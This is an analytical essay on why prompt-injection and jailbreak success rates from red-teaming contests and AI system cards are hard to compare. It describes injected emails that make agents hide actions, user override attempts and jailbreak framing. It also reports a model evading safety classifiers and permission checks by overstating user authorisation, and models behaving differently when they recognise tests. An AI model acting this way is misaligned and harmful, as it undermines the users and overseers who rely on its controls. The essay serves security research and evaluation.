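The overall rate of 12.7% is more than twice the direct rate of 5.7% and less than half the indirect rate of 27.1%. About a third of the sessions must have been indirect, because 0.67 × 5.7% + 0.33 × 27.1% is roughly 12.7%. The same models would have scored 16.4% if half the sessions had been indirect, and 7.8% if a tenth had been. As in the earlier example of two companies' tests, the total depends on the mix of attacks. Here the mix came from the organisers' list of scenarios and the contestants' choices, so it has no particular connection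 to the attacks any company receives.

The direct rate of 5.7% also combines bypassed refusals with violations of the instruction hierarchy, so it doesn't measure either one alone. When Gray Swan (2025) announced the results, it called two of the four types of violation "Instruction Hierarchy Violations" and gave the example of a homework helper that does all the homework. The paper renamed them prohibited content and prohibited actions. Some direct scenarios asked for things a model would probably refuse even without a system prompt, such as sending spam to promote a fraudulent investment. Others broke only the developer's rules. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Gray Swan's recap, Croft describes one in which contestants had to lure a finance agent off topic and get it to explain why cereal is a soup. The paper calls all 1.8 million attempts prompt injections, while Croft's subtitle calls the contest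 a "jailbreak showdown".

The success rate of indirect attacks was almost five times that of direct ones, but this doesn't mean models are almost five times as vulnerable to them, because the direct and indirect scenarios had different goals and nobody equalised their difficulty. One of the five contestants who tied for the most successes told Croft that he found indirect injections much harder. Indirect attacks could still have had the higher success rate if, for example, beginners spent most of their time on direct attacks and failed. Direct attackers could also talk with the agent over several turns, while indirect attackers had to put everything into one piece of text.

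The same contest's success rate can be given as 3.5%, 12.7% or 100%, each correct for its own definition. Gray Swan's announcement divides successes by chats, which gives about 3.5% overall and between 1.47% and 6.49% for individual models. The paper gives 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and the two totals would fit if a session contained three or four chats on average. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the contests, cites one violation in every 25 chats, but also a success rate of 100%. In the paper, the 100% means that contestants broke every model on every target behaviour at least once.

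Judging errors probably pushed the count up. Programs and language models scored the entries, and contestants could appeal rejections, ultimately to a person at the UK institute, but they had no reason to appeal a success they didn't deserve. Zou and colleagues read some of the accepted entries and found several undeserved successes. One contestant had to make an agent write in French, which its rules forbade, and got credit for having it repeat "week-end" a hundred times. Another had to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, but got credit for convincing it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated.

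### Contests limited to indirect injection

Gray Swan's next contest for agents avoided mixing direct and indirect attacks by requiring every attack to arrive in something the agent read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, the injected text told an email assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

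The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants decided which attempts to submit for judging, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded, so the choice of denominator again changes the success rate by a factor of four.

These figures don't show that agents became much safer after the 2025 contest, where the rate was 27.1%. The two contests used different models and scenarios, and the 27.1% was a share of sessions. The newer contest also set a stricter standard by requiring concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only around half of those cases also met the criteria for the reply.

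The models' ranking changes even within this one class of attack. The contest covered agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. For nearly every model, attacks on tool-calling agents succeeded most often, but attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often when it operated a computer (1.1%) than when it called tools (0.6%). The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% and 8.9%). A company that only wants an email assistant would therefore overestimate the gap between Gemini and its rivals if it used the overall ranking.

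Dziemian and colleagues also collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the most vulnerable, with 45% of the attacks working against it, compared with 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The first ranking depended on the contestants, and this one depends just as much on which attacks were collected, because most of those attacks had originally succeeded against weaker models.

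It is harder to tell whether models rank differently for direct and indirect attacks, because Gray Swan's 2025 ranking of models combines both, and the paper's separate rates are averages over all the models. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models ranked differently for single-message attacks than for attacks spread over a conversation. The 2025 contest allowed conversations only in direct attacks, so a difference between its direct and indirect rankings would be unsurprising, but this evidence is circumstantial.

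Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now publishes some refusal-bypass results separately. In November 2026, it reported that jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither model was in the indirect-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, so the two rankings can't be compared. Gray Swan could probably settle whether they agree by publishing both rates for the same models.

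The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the indirect-injection contest through August 2026. It also describes a three-week public contest for indirect attacks on the kind of agents that companies deploy, and calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its type. This is probably the contest that Kahn (2026) reported in October in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, with $300,000 in prizes for ways to "jailbreak" models. If so, the *Fortune* article used the wrong name for a contest that had carefully separated injection from jailbreaking.

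### Why contest totals are poor estimates of risk

Separating the classes of attack removes one source of error, but the totals would still be poor estimates of risk because contestants choose where to spend their effort. The 2025 contest credited each person with only one success per model and target behaviour, so contestants had good reason to move on once an attack worked and to keep trying where it didn't.

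Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time in one scenario and 1% of the time in another, and that 100 people try each scenario until they succeed. They need about 200 attempts for the first and 10,000 for the second. The contest's overall success rate is then 200 in 10,200 attempts, or about 2%. If the contestants had made equally many attempts in both scenarios, the rate would have been 25.5%.

The 2025 results fit this pattern. The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the hardest to break and drew 110,089 and 118,905 chats, while Llama 3.1 405B, which was among the easiest, drew 57,382. But people don't always concentrate on the hardest target. In the contest for indirect attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 drew about 12,000 attempts, fewer than the roughly 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was easier to break.

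Prizes affect which models competitors attack. HackAPrompt's organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target because it was well known and was the playground's default. But they doubled the score for breaking ChatGPT and offered a separate $2,000 prize for FlanT5-XXL. ChatGPT drew 276,506 playground prompts and FlanT5-XXL drew 227,801, while GPT-3 drew only 55,854. The scoring also influenced how competitors attacked. ChatGPT tended to add words after the required phrase, which disqualified the answer, so one team found a way to leave it no room for extra words. This raised scores considerably, but a real attacker who wanted abusive text or a password would seldom care about a few extra words.

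Gray Swan's 2025 rules for the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* allotted $86,000 of the $171,800 in prizes to the contestants with the most successful attacks. They divided another $45,000 equally among successful attacks, so disclosing a patient's medical record earned the same share as explaining that cereal is a soup. Speed broke ties, and one leading contestant, whom Croft quotes, called the contest a race and said that his prompts were not best practice. A thief who wants one company's customer list has different incentives, because he needs only one success against one target and can take months to get it.

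The number of successes also overstates how many weaknesses the contestants found. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were at most 968 combinations to break, so the 62,000 successes average about 64 per combination. Five people tied at 924 successes, which is exactly 21 times 44 and suggests that each of them broke every scenario on 21 models. Another thousand contestants as able as these five would have added hundreds of thousands of successes but hardly any new combinations.

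Removing duplicates helps only a little. Dziemian and colleagues deleted exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but a copy with one character changed still counted as a new attack. The successful attacks they collected included 63 near-copies of one template, all from one person, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of all activity. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports on research in which training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection of attacks may be the same attack repeated.

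Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge much of this and warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployments. They are more confident in how the models rank. Contestants saw the models under random names, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. These are good reasons to trust large differences, such as the one between 0.5% and 8.5%, but they are less help with small ones because a few skilled people made most of the attempts.

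The paper also describes its rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single injected text, because contestants saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger. The organisers had asked companies to switch off any extra filters. Real attackers seldom have these advantages. But the rates average over beginners and failed experiments, and an attacker who already has a working text will do far better. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half worked again. The 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore greatly understates the chance of success for someone who has one of the 44 attacks collected against it and faces the same scenario.

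### The case for holding contests

The organisers' main argument for contests doesn't depend on the rates. A fixed test contains existing attacks, and developers can train a model to resist those without making it safer against new ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that people in a contest adapt to the model in front of them, as real attackers do, and so discover what a dedicated adversary could find. CAISI's earlier tests support this, since new attacks did far better in them than existing ones. Gray Swan adds that large public contests find problems that companies' internal testing misses. It sells testing and monitoring, so it benefits when people worry about such problems, but the attacks succeeded regardless of its motives.

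One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, no matter who chose the target or how many other attempts failed. For example, the wide success of the template that worked in 21 scenarios suggests that several companies' models share a weakness, even though its 63 near-copies are little evidence of how often agents will encounter it. A developer who learned of the template could look for the common cause instead of fixing each scenario separately.

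Running the attacks again also showed how well attacks on one model work against others, which a success rate alone would not show. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL worked against Claude Opus 4.5. Defenders can use this to decide which attacks to study first. The participating companies receive the attacks on their own models, and they and others can use the attacks to build tests for later models.

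A contest in which every attack fails is harder to interpret. Willison (2026) discussed a public test of an AI assistant in which all 6,000 attempts failed. He thought that laboratories' training against injection seemed to be making attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying a system where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.05%, an assistant that read 2,000 hostile emails would still be fooled once on average. The calculation also applies only to attackers like those who took part, and Willison's concern was that someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed.

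## What AI companies report in system cards

AI companies attack their own models before release and publish the results in system cards, which describe what a new model can do, how the company tested it and what risks it found. Buyers and journalists use the cards to compare models. These comparisons are often misleading, because each company chooses its own tests and a single card can contain several attack success rates that measure different things.

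### Separate tables for separate failures

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) describes its attack tests in unusual detail. It separately reports how often the model refuses malicious requests from its user and how often it obeys instructions planted in data. The card has no section on hierarchy violations.

| Test | What the rate counts | Tries | Do attacks adapt to the model? | Safeguards | Judge |
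|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests to a coding agent | Refusals, from 49 prompts | 10 runs per prompt, averaged | No | Off, then on | Not named |
| Gray Swan benchmark for agents with tools | Successful attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | No, the attacks come from earlier contests | Not stated | Not named; Gray Swan ran the test |
| Injection in coding | Successful attacks | 1 and 200 | Yes | Off | Not named |
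| Injection in computer use | Successful attacks | 1 and 200 | Yes | Off, then on | Not named |
| Injection in a browser | Successes among the attacks the model encountered | 100 per environment | Yes | Off, old set, new set | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Safeguards here are protections around the model, such as extra instructions or a classifier that flags suspicious text.

The top two rows both involve ten tries but count them differently. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 refused the malicious coding requests 77.8% of the time, averaged over ten runs of each prompt. It therefore complied in about 22% of runs, but this average doesn't show how many of the requests would succeed at least once for a user who asks ten times. Gray Swan's ten-attempt rate does measure this for its own attacks, since it counts an attack as successful if any of the ten attempts works. Judging by Anthropic's description, the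 coding prompts are also plain malicious requests, so the refusal rate doesn't show how well the model resists a skilled jailbreaker.

In the browser test, Anthropic divides the number of successful attacks by the number of planted instructions each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and some encounter more than others. This avoids penalizing a model for exploring more pages, but it leaves out any protection a model gets from never opening the hostile page. Anthropic found that the judge sometimes counts a failed attack as a success but almost never misses a real one, so the reported rates are probably too high.

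Reporting refusals and injections in separate tables shows trade-offs that a combined score would hide. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model tested, but did about as well as its predecessor or better on every injection test. The improvement isn't uniform, since Anthropic adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Four months earlier, by contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that the model refused harmful requests better than Opus 4.7 but was weaker against injection until Anthropic added safeguards. A score that pooled refusals with injections could have stayed the same through both releases.

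Anthropic has kept this arrangement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the company's November 2026 models, and its headings follow the card's numbering. It has one chapter for safeguards and harmful requests and a separate section for prompt injection in agents.

### The origin of the 4.7% figure

VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The model's system card gives much lower rates for coding. With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, an automated attacker that learned from its failures succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. In the standard mode, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

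The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the three higher figures to Gray Swan's benchmark, which is almost certainly correct. VentureBeat gives 4.7% as the benchmark score later in the same article. It also says Opus 4.5 is roughly seven times as resistant as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in coding, which fits the card's rates after 200 attempts (70.0% for Sonnet and 10.0% for Opus). A rate of 63.0% for Opus would have been hardly any improvement.

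The card shows the benchmark's results in two charts, one covering only indirect injections and the other also including direct injections and jailbreaks. VentureBeat doesn't specify which chart its 4.7% figure comes from. If it comes from the second, it is a pooled rate that includes users bypassing refusals or overriding a developer's rules, as well as instructions from third parties.

Adding the direct attacks and jailbreaks raised all the success rates. This is surprising because direct attacks succeeded much less often than indirect ones in Gray Swan's 2025 contest (5.7% compared with 27.1%). The benchmark draws on attacks from the same platform, but Gray Swan kept only a subset that worked against several models. The many direct attacks that failed therefore lowered the contest's rate but never entered the benchmark. Selection may not be the whole explanation, because the models also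 differ. Still, someone could cite the benchmark to argue that direct attacks are the greater danger, or the contest to argue the reverse.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 38.2% after ten tries and 99.2% after a hundred. The reported rates of 33.6% and 63.0% are lower because some goals are harder to achieve than others. Suppose that attacks never work on 37% of the goals and work 7.5% of the time on each of the rest. The success rate is then 4.7% after one try, 34.1% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, close to the reported figures. The real goals surely don't divide so neatly, and other mixtures would fit too. But in a mixture like this one, an attacker who has failed a hundred times at one goal gains little from trying the same kinds of attack again, while someone who picks an easier goal will probably succeed.

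The same pattern is stronger in the coding test. With a 0.3% chance of success on each of 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 45%, but the actual rate was 10.0%. The attacker also learned as it went, which should have pushed the rate above 45%. Most of the goals must therefore have been very hard to achieve with these methods.

### Zero successes on how many goals?

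VentureBeat correctly reported a 0% attack success rate in computer use, where an agent operates a computer through its screen. With extended thinking, no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded even after 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. In the standard mode, the success rate after 200 attempts was 28.6% without safeguards and 14.3% with them.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of goals in this test, but it was probably 14 or a multiple of 14. The rates after 200 attempts for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are 0%, 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%, which are all multiples of 1/14. The corresponding rates in coding are all multiples of 1/40.

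Zero successful attacks on 14 goals is a good result, but it is weak evidence of immunity. Even if attacks could eventually succeed on 19% of all such goals, a random sample of 14 would contain none of those goals about one time in twenty. Each goal also changes the success rate by about seven percentage points. After 200 attempts, attacks had succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 on 85.7% of goals without safeguards and 92.9% with them. That difference is probably a single goal, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards made the model less secure.

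In February 2026, ten weeks after the Opus 4.5 card reported zero, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that attacks on it in computer use, again with extended thinking, succeeded 78.6% of the time after 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These rates equal 11/14 and 8/14. Anthropic had written in the Opus 4.5 card that it would develop stronger attacks because the existing ones no longer found anything. The increase may therefore come from a better attacker, a weaker model or both, and a buyer can't tell from the two cards alone whether the model became easier to hijack.

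Anthropic reduces this problem by testing several models together and reporting their results in one table. For example, the coding test lists Sonnet 4.5 next to Opus 4.5, so the improvement from 70.0% to 10.0% compares two models under the same attacker. Combining numbers from different cards loses this advantage.

Finding no successful attacks is more informative when the test is larger. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. The same calculation as before gives an upper limit of about 2.3% of similar scenarios, compared with 19% for the 14 goals. The Decoder also reports that the success rate on a Gray Swan injection test after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The Opus 4.5 card gives rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, so the 2.0% can't be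 added to that series.

### The model and the product

Even within one card, two tables can describe different systems. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports tests of malicious requests run without the additional safeguards that customers get. In these tests, the model refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and 85.7% of malicious computer-use tasks.

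The injection tests in the same chapter include one of the product's safeguards. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead, and Anthropic reproduced this switch in its tests. The injection rate therefore describes a product that sometimes runs on another model, whereas the refusal rate describes a model on its own. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that every successful attack in the card's tests ran on Opus 4.8. If so, the injection rate for Fable 5.1 depends mainly on how often the classifier triggers the switch and how well Opus 4.8 resists the attack. That rate is useful to the product's customers, but a researcher who wants to know whether the new model's training worked would need results without the switch.

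The system prompt can matter as much as a classifier. In a test of requests about disordered eating, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer 95.7% of the time without a system prompt and 99.4% with the one used on Anthropic's chat site. The share of potentially harmful answers fell from about 4.3% to 0.6%. A company that builds on the model with its own system prompt can't assume it will get the lower rate.

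Models may also behave differently in a test than in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which a judge looked for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and choosing its actions accordingly. The judge found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The audit looked for misconduct in general, not successful injections, but the same doubt applies to injection tests, because a model that recognises a simulated mailbox may treat a suspicious email more carefully than it would in a real one.

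### How OpenAI and Google differ

OpenAI pays more attention to hierarchy violations than Anthropic does in these cards. Its ranking puts system messages above those from an application's developer, and the developer's above the user's. In a post on instruction-hierarchy training, OpenAI lists a separate score for each pair, where 1 is perfect:

| Conflict | GPT-5 Mini | After additional training |
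|---|---|---|
| System and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| System and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |

An average of the three would have risen from 0.84 to 0.92 and hidden the lack of progress on conflicts between system and developer. The last row is the most relevant to someone building an email assistant, because it concerns whether the developer's rules hold when a user asks for something else. None of the rows covers a stranger's email, which enters the conversation as data from a tool. The naming is also untidy, since two other tests in the same list are called "TutorJailbreak" even though they too concern conflicts between a user and someone higher in the ranking.

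OpenAI's claims about refusal bypass can be less specific. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sessions. OpenAI bases this on offline tests and on jailbreak testing inside and outside the company. Including longer sessions is useful because many jailbreaks develop over several messages. But the claim only ranks two of OpenAI's own models, so a buyer can't use it to compare Astra with Claude or Gemini.

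Six days after release, OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The clarification concerns the card's alignment tests, which check for misbehaviour by the model itself, but it applies equally to Anthropic's zero in computer use.

Google has published much of its work on prompt injection separately from its general model reports. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) announced a white paper on protecting Gemini 2.5 from instructions hidden in emails, documents and websites. That paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), covers only third-party injection, so its results are not mixed with those for other kinds of attack. It describes how Google continuously tests successive versions of Gemini with adaptive attacks,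 which change in response to the model's defences.

VentureBeat found that Google disclosed relative improvements for Gemini 3 but no absolute rates. A company that halves the success rate of injections may have cut it from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. An email firm could reasonably use an assistant with a 1% rate if it took some precautions, but at 40% it would have to assume that any determined stranger could take control of the assistant.

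### Different quantities in one comparison

VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.5 includes a long table that compares the model with several from OpenAI. Two rows about attacks contain these figures:

| Row | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Earlier OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at one attempt, "coding" | 4.7%, from Gray Swan's benchmark for agents with tools | 89%, from two outside companies' tests before OpenAI patched the model | 5%, for getting malicious code from o1 |
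| Prompt injection defence | 96% of attacks prevented in tool use | About 20% of attacks successful, in a test by Fujitsu | 0.86, for o3 and o4-mini in conflicts between system and developer |

The figures in the top row don't show that Opus 4.5 and o1 are about equally secure, or that GPT-5 is far less secure, because they don't measure the same thing. The figure for Opus isn't about coding, and the figure for o1 measures whether the model writes malicious code on request, which is a refusal bypass. VentureBeat doesn't specify what kind of attack produced the 89% for GPT-5, but it reports that the rate fell below 1% within two weeks of patching. A buyer who relied on the table would therefore have been comparing a model that OpenAI had already changed.

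The other row mixes success rates with prevention rates. Expressed as failure rates, the results are 4% for Opus 4.5, 14% for o3 and o4-mini, and 20% for GPT-5. These figures can't be used to rank the models by safety, because the 14% comes from conflicts between two trusted parties and needn't involve an outsider. The 4% and 20% both concern injection, but they come from different testers using different attacks, and VentureBeat doesn't report how many attempts were allowed in either test. If Fujitsu's attacks were stronger than Anthropic's, GPT-5 could be more resistant than Opus 4.5.

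The article also mentions that success rates in the 2025 contest ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% by model, immediately before giving Opus 4.5's score of 4.7%. The benchmark, unlike the contest, consists of attacks with a record of success, so Opus 4.5 may well have done better than all 22 models in the contest, even though its score falls within their range.

VentureBeat warns that the companies' metrics and methods differ, and that Opus 4.5's 0% in computer use and o1's 5% for malicious code don't measure the same thing. It sensibly advises buyers to look for the test that matches their own threats rather than ask which model is safer. But it also says the gap in injection results suggests that Anthropic has hardened its agents against hostile tool output. Anthropic's own tests are some evidence for that, since Opus 4.5 did much better than Sonnet 4.5 against the same attacker. The gap between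 the companies' figures adds no evidence, because it could be entirely due to differences between the tests.

One comparison between companies in the article is much sounder, because a single tester ran the same benchmark on three companies' models with the same number of tries. On this benchmark, from Gray Swan, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, 12.5% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% against OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The results still depend on which attacks Gray Swan selected and may combine several kinds of failure, but they support the claim that Opus 4.5 resisted these attacks best.

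### What companies leave out, and why

Anthropic often publishes the size of its tests of harmful requests. The Fable 5.1 card lists 61 malicious coding prompts, 112 computer-use tasks and 300 harmful requests about elections, so the 99.67% harmless rate on the election requests means one bad answer. The Opus 4.5 card omits the test sizes for its injection results in coding and computer use, so readers have to guess them from the decimals. Readers also can't tell which goals the attacks achieved. Attacks succeeded on 10% of goals in coding, which is much more serious if those goals were stealing passwords than if they were adding a harmless comment to a file.

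Companies have good reasons to keep the attacks themselves secret. A working attack is useful to criminals, particularly if it also works on other companies' models. Published attacks lose their value as a test once developers train on them, either deliberately or by accident through data collected from the web. A detailed list of the goals attackers achieved could direct others to the weakest parts of a product before the company has repaired them.

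None of these reasons for withholding details applies to the number of goals, the attempt budget or the judge. Knowing that a test had 14 goals doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study of three Claude models, shows how much a tester can disclose. It reports using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of automated jailbreak, and counting a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Such a strict panel may miss some real successes, but readers can take that into account, and the panel was the same for all three models. The study covers only refusal bypass, so it can't replace the injection results in a system card.

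Exposure is harder to disclose because a company may not know, for example, how often strangers plant instructions in its customers' email. To find out, it would have to inspect private messages and recognise attacks designed to look ordinary. Publishing the result might also embarrass the company or reveal how customers use the product.

Anthropic does publish a related figure from its own internal use. While monitoring Mythos 5.1, the company found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases in which it started other agents with permission checks switched off. The model did this to finish the user's task, with no attacker involved, so these cases come close to hierarchy violations. They occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored model outputs. Unlike any benchmark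 result, this rate is based on actual work, but without the total number of outputs, nobody outside the company can estimate how many cases there were.

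## Instruction-hierarchy training and the argument for one category

OpenAI scores each kind of instruction conflict separately, but its researchers have also made the best argument for treating all these failures as one category. They argue that jailbreaks, injections and hierarchy violations have the same cause, and that a single kind of training reduces them all. If so, a combined total might measure one underlying weakness and would be less misleading than the earlier examples suggest.

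### The missing ranking

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) traced these attacks to one flaw. Models often gave text from users and strangers the same priority as the developer's system prompt. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so that a stranger's code can read private files. Operating systems prevent this by giving programs different privileges, and they proposed doing the same for instructions. The system prompt has the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and, last, results from tools.

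The ranking describes several attacks in the same way. A user overrides the developer by getting a translation service to do something else, or by extracting a system prompt that the developer wanted to keep secret. A stranger overrides the user by sending an email that makes an assistant forward the whole inbox. In the paper's example of a jailbreak, the system prompt tells the model to be harmless, and the user says that safe mode is off and asks for help with a phishing email.

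A model that ignored all lower-ranked text would be useless, so the team separated instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones from those that conflict with them. A car sales bot should obey a user who asks it to speak Spanish, but not one who tells it to sell a car for a dollar. Willison (2024) highlighted this point in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a short post named after the paper, and called the paper by far the most detailed he had seen from OpenAI on prompt injection.

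To teach compatible instructions, the researchers took requests such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish and split them into pieces. They put the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text, or to refuse if that left no way to proceed. The details varied with the attack:

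| Attack | What the model learned to do | Compatible instructions in training |
|---|---|---|
| User overrides an open-ended assistant | Ignore the instruction, or refuse | Yes, and it learned to follow them |
| User puts instructions into text for a fixed task, such as translation | Process them as part of the text | None, because the task never changes |
| Web page contains instructions | Answer as if they were absent | None |
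| User asks for the system prompt | Refuse | Yes, such as asking whether the assistant has a browser |
| Jailbreak | Nothing, because the team left these out | None |

The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had the same general training but not the examples. The trained model did better on all the main attack tests, and the largest improvement, 63%, was in protecting the system prompt. It also improved by up to 34% on jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than the browser, all of which had been left out of training. The team concluded that the model had internalised the ranking. Only describing the ranking in the system prompt helped much less.

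The improvement of over 30% on jailbreaks is weaker evidence for a shared cause than it looks. In these tests, the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, which the ranking places at the top, so learning to favour higher-ranked text would not have helped the model resist them. Something else must have helped, perhaps a general tendency to resist text that looks like an attack. That would also explain why the trained model refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks more often. Wallace and colleagues write that jailbreaks "often don't specifically conflict" with a model's earlier instructions.

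OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also applied hierarchy training to GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024. Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested that model and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

### The Model Spec's chain of command

OpenAI has since built the ranking into its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has these levels:

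| Level | Source | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI's rules and system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | The company that builds the application | OpenAI |
| User | The person using it | OpenAI and the developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Developers and users, even implicitly |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's own messages | Not applicable |

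This differs from the 2024 ranking in two ways that matter for counting. There is now a level above every message, so a refusal can rest on a rule that appears nowhere in the conversation. Text from tools, which used to have the lowest rank, now has no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. For example, if a user asks the assistant to follow the instructions in an email from his boss, those instructions gain some authority.

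OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The parties' order of authority has not changed. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

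A ranking with several levels allows many possible conflicts. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, with the platform's rules at the top, then the developer's prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's messages, and data from tools. Any two levels can conflict, which gives 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and a model can handle some of them well and others badly. The three events from the email assistant involve different pairs. The cruel message is a conflict between the user and the platform, the overlong summary between the user and the developer, and the newsletter between a tool result and the user.

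*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes jailbreaks as users overriding a system instruction to be safe, and injections as tool results overriding users. It criticises existing rankings for relying on a few fixed labels. For instance, a colleague's calendar and a stranger's email both reach the assistant as tool results, though most people would trust the colleague more. If researchers add levels, the number of pairs of levels that a single score covers will grow quickly.

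### IHEval's nine conflicts

If the failures share a cause, a model that handles one conflict well should usually handle the others well too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, provide a way to check this. Their benchmark has 3,538 examples in nine tasks and reports each task separately. A program scores every answer from 0 to 100 by how well the model carried out the higher-ranked instruction. The table shows six of the tasks for three models from 2024:

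| Conflict | Attacker? | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Qwen-2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a format that the system prompt rules out | No | 49.5 | 33.9 | 35.8 |
| User asks for another task than classifying text | No | 99.7 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Text from a tool happens to contain an instruction | No | 63.8 | 43.6 | 26.2 |
| User tries to make a security system grant access | Yes | 91.2 | 70.3 | 36.8 |
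| User tries to extract the system prompt | Yes | 96.7 | 95.5 | 34.7 |
| Outsider adds an instruction to a tool result | Yes | 62.5 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Average of all nine tasks | | 70.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |

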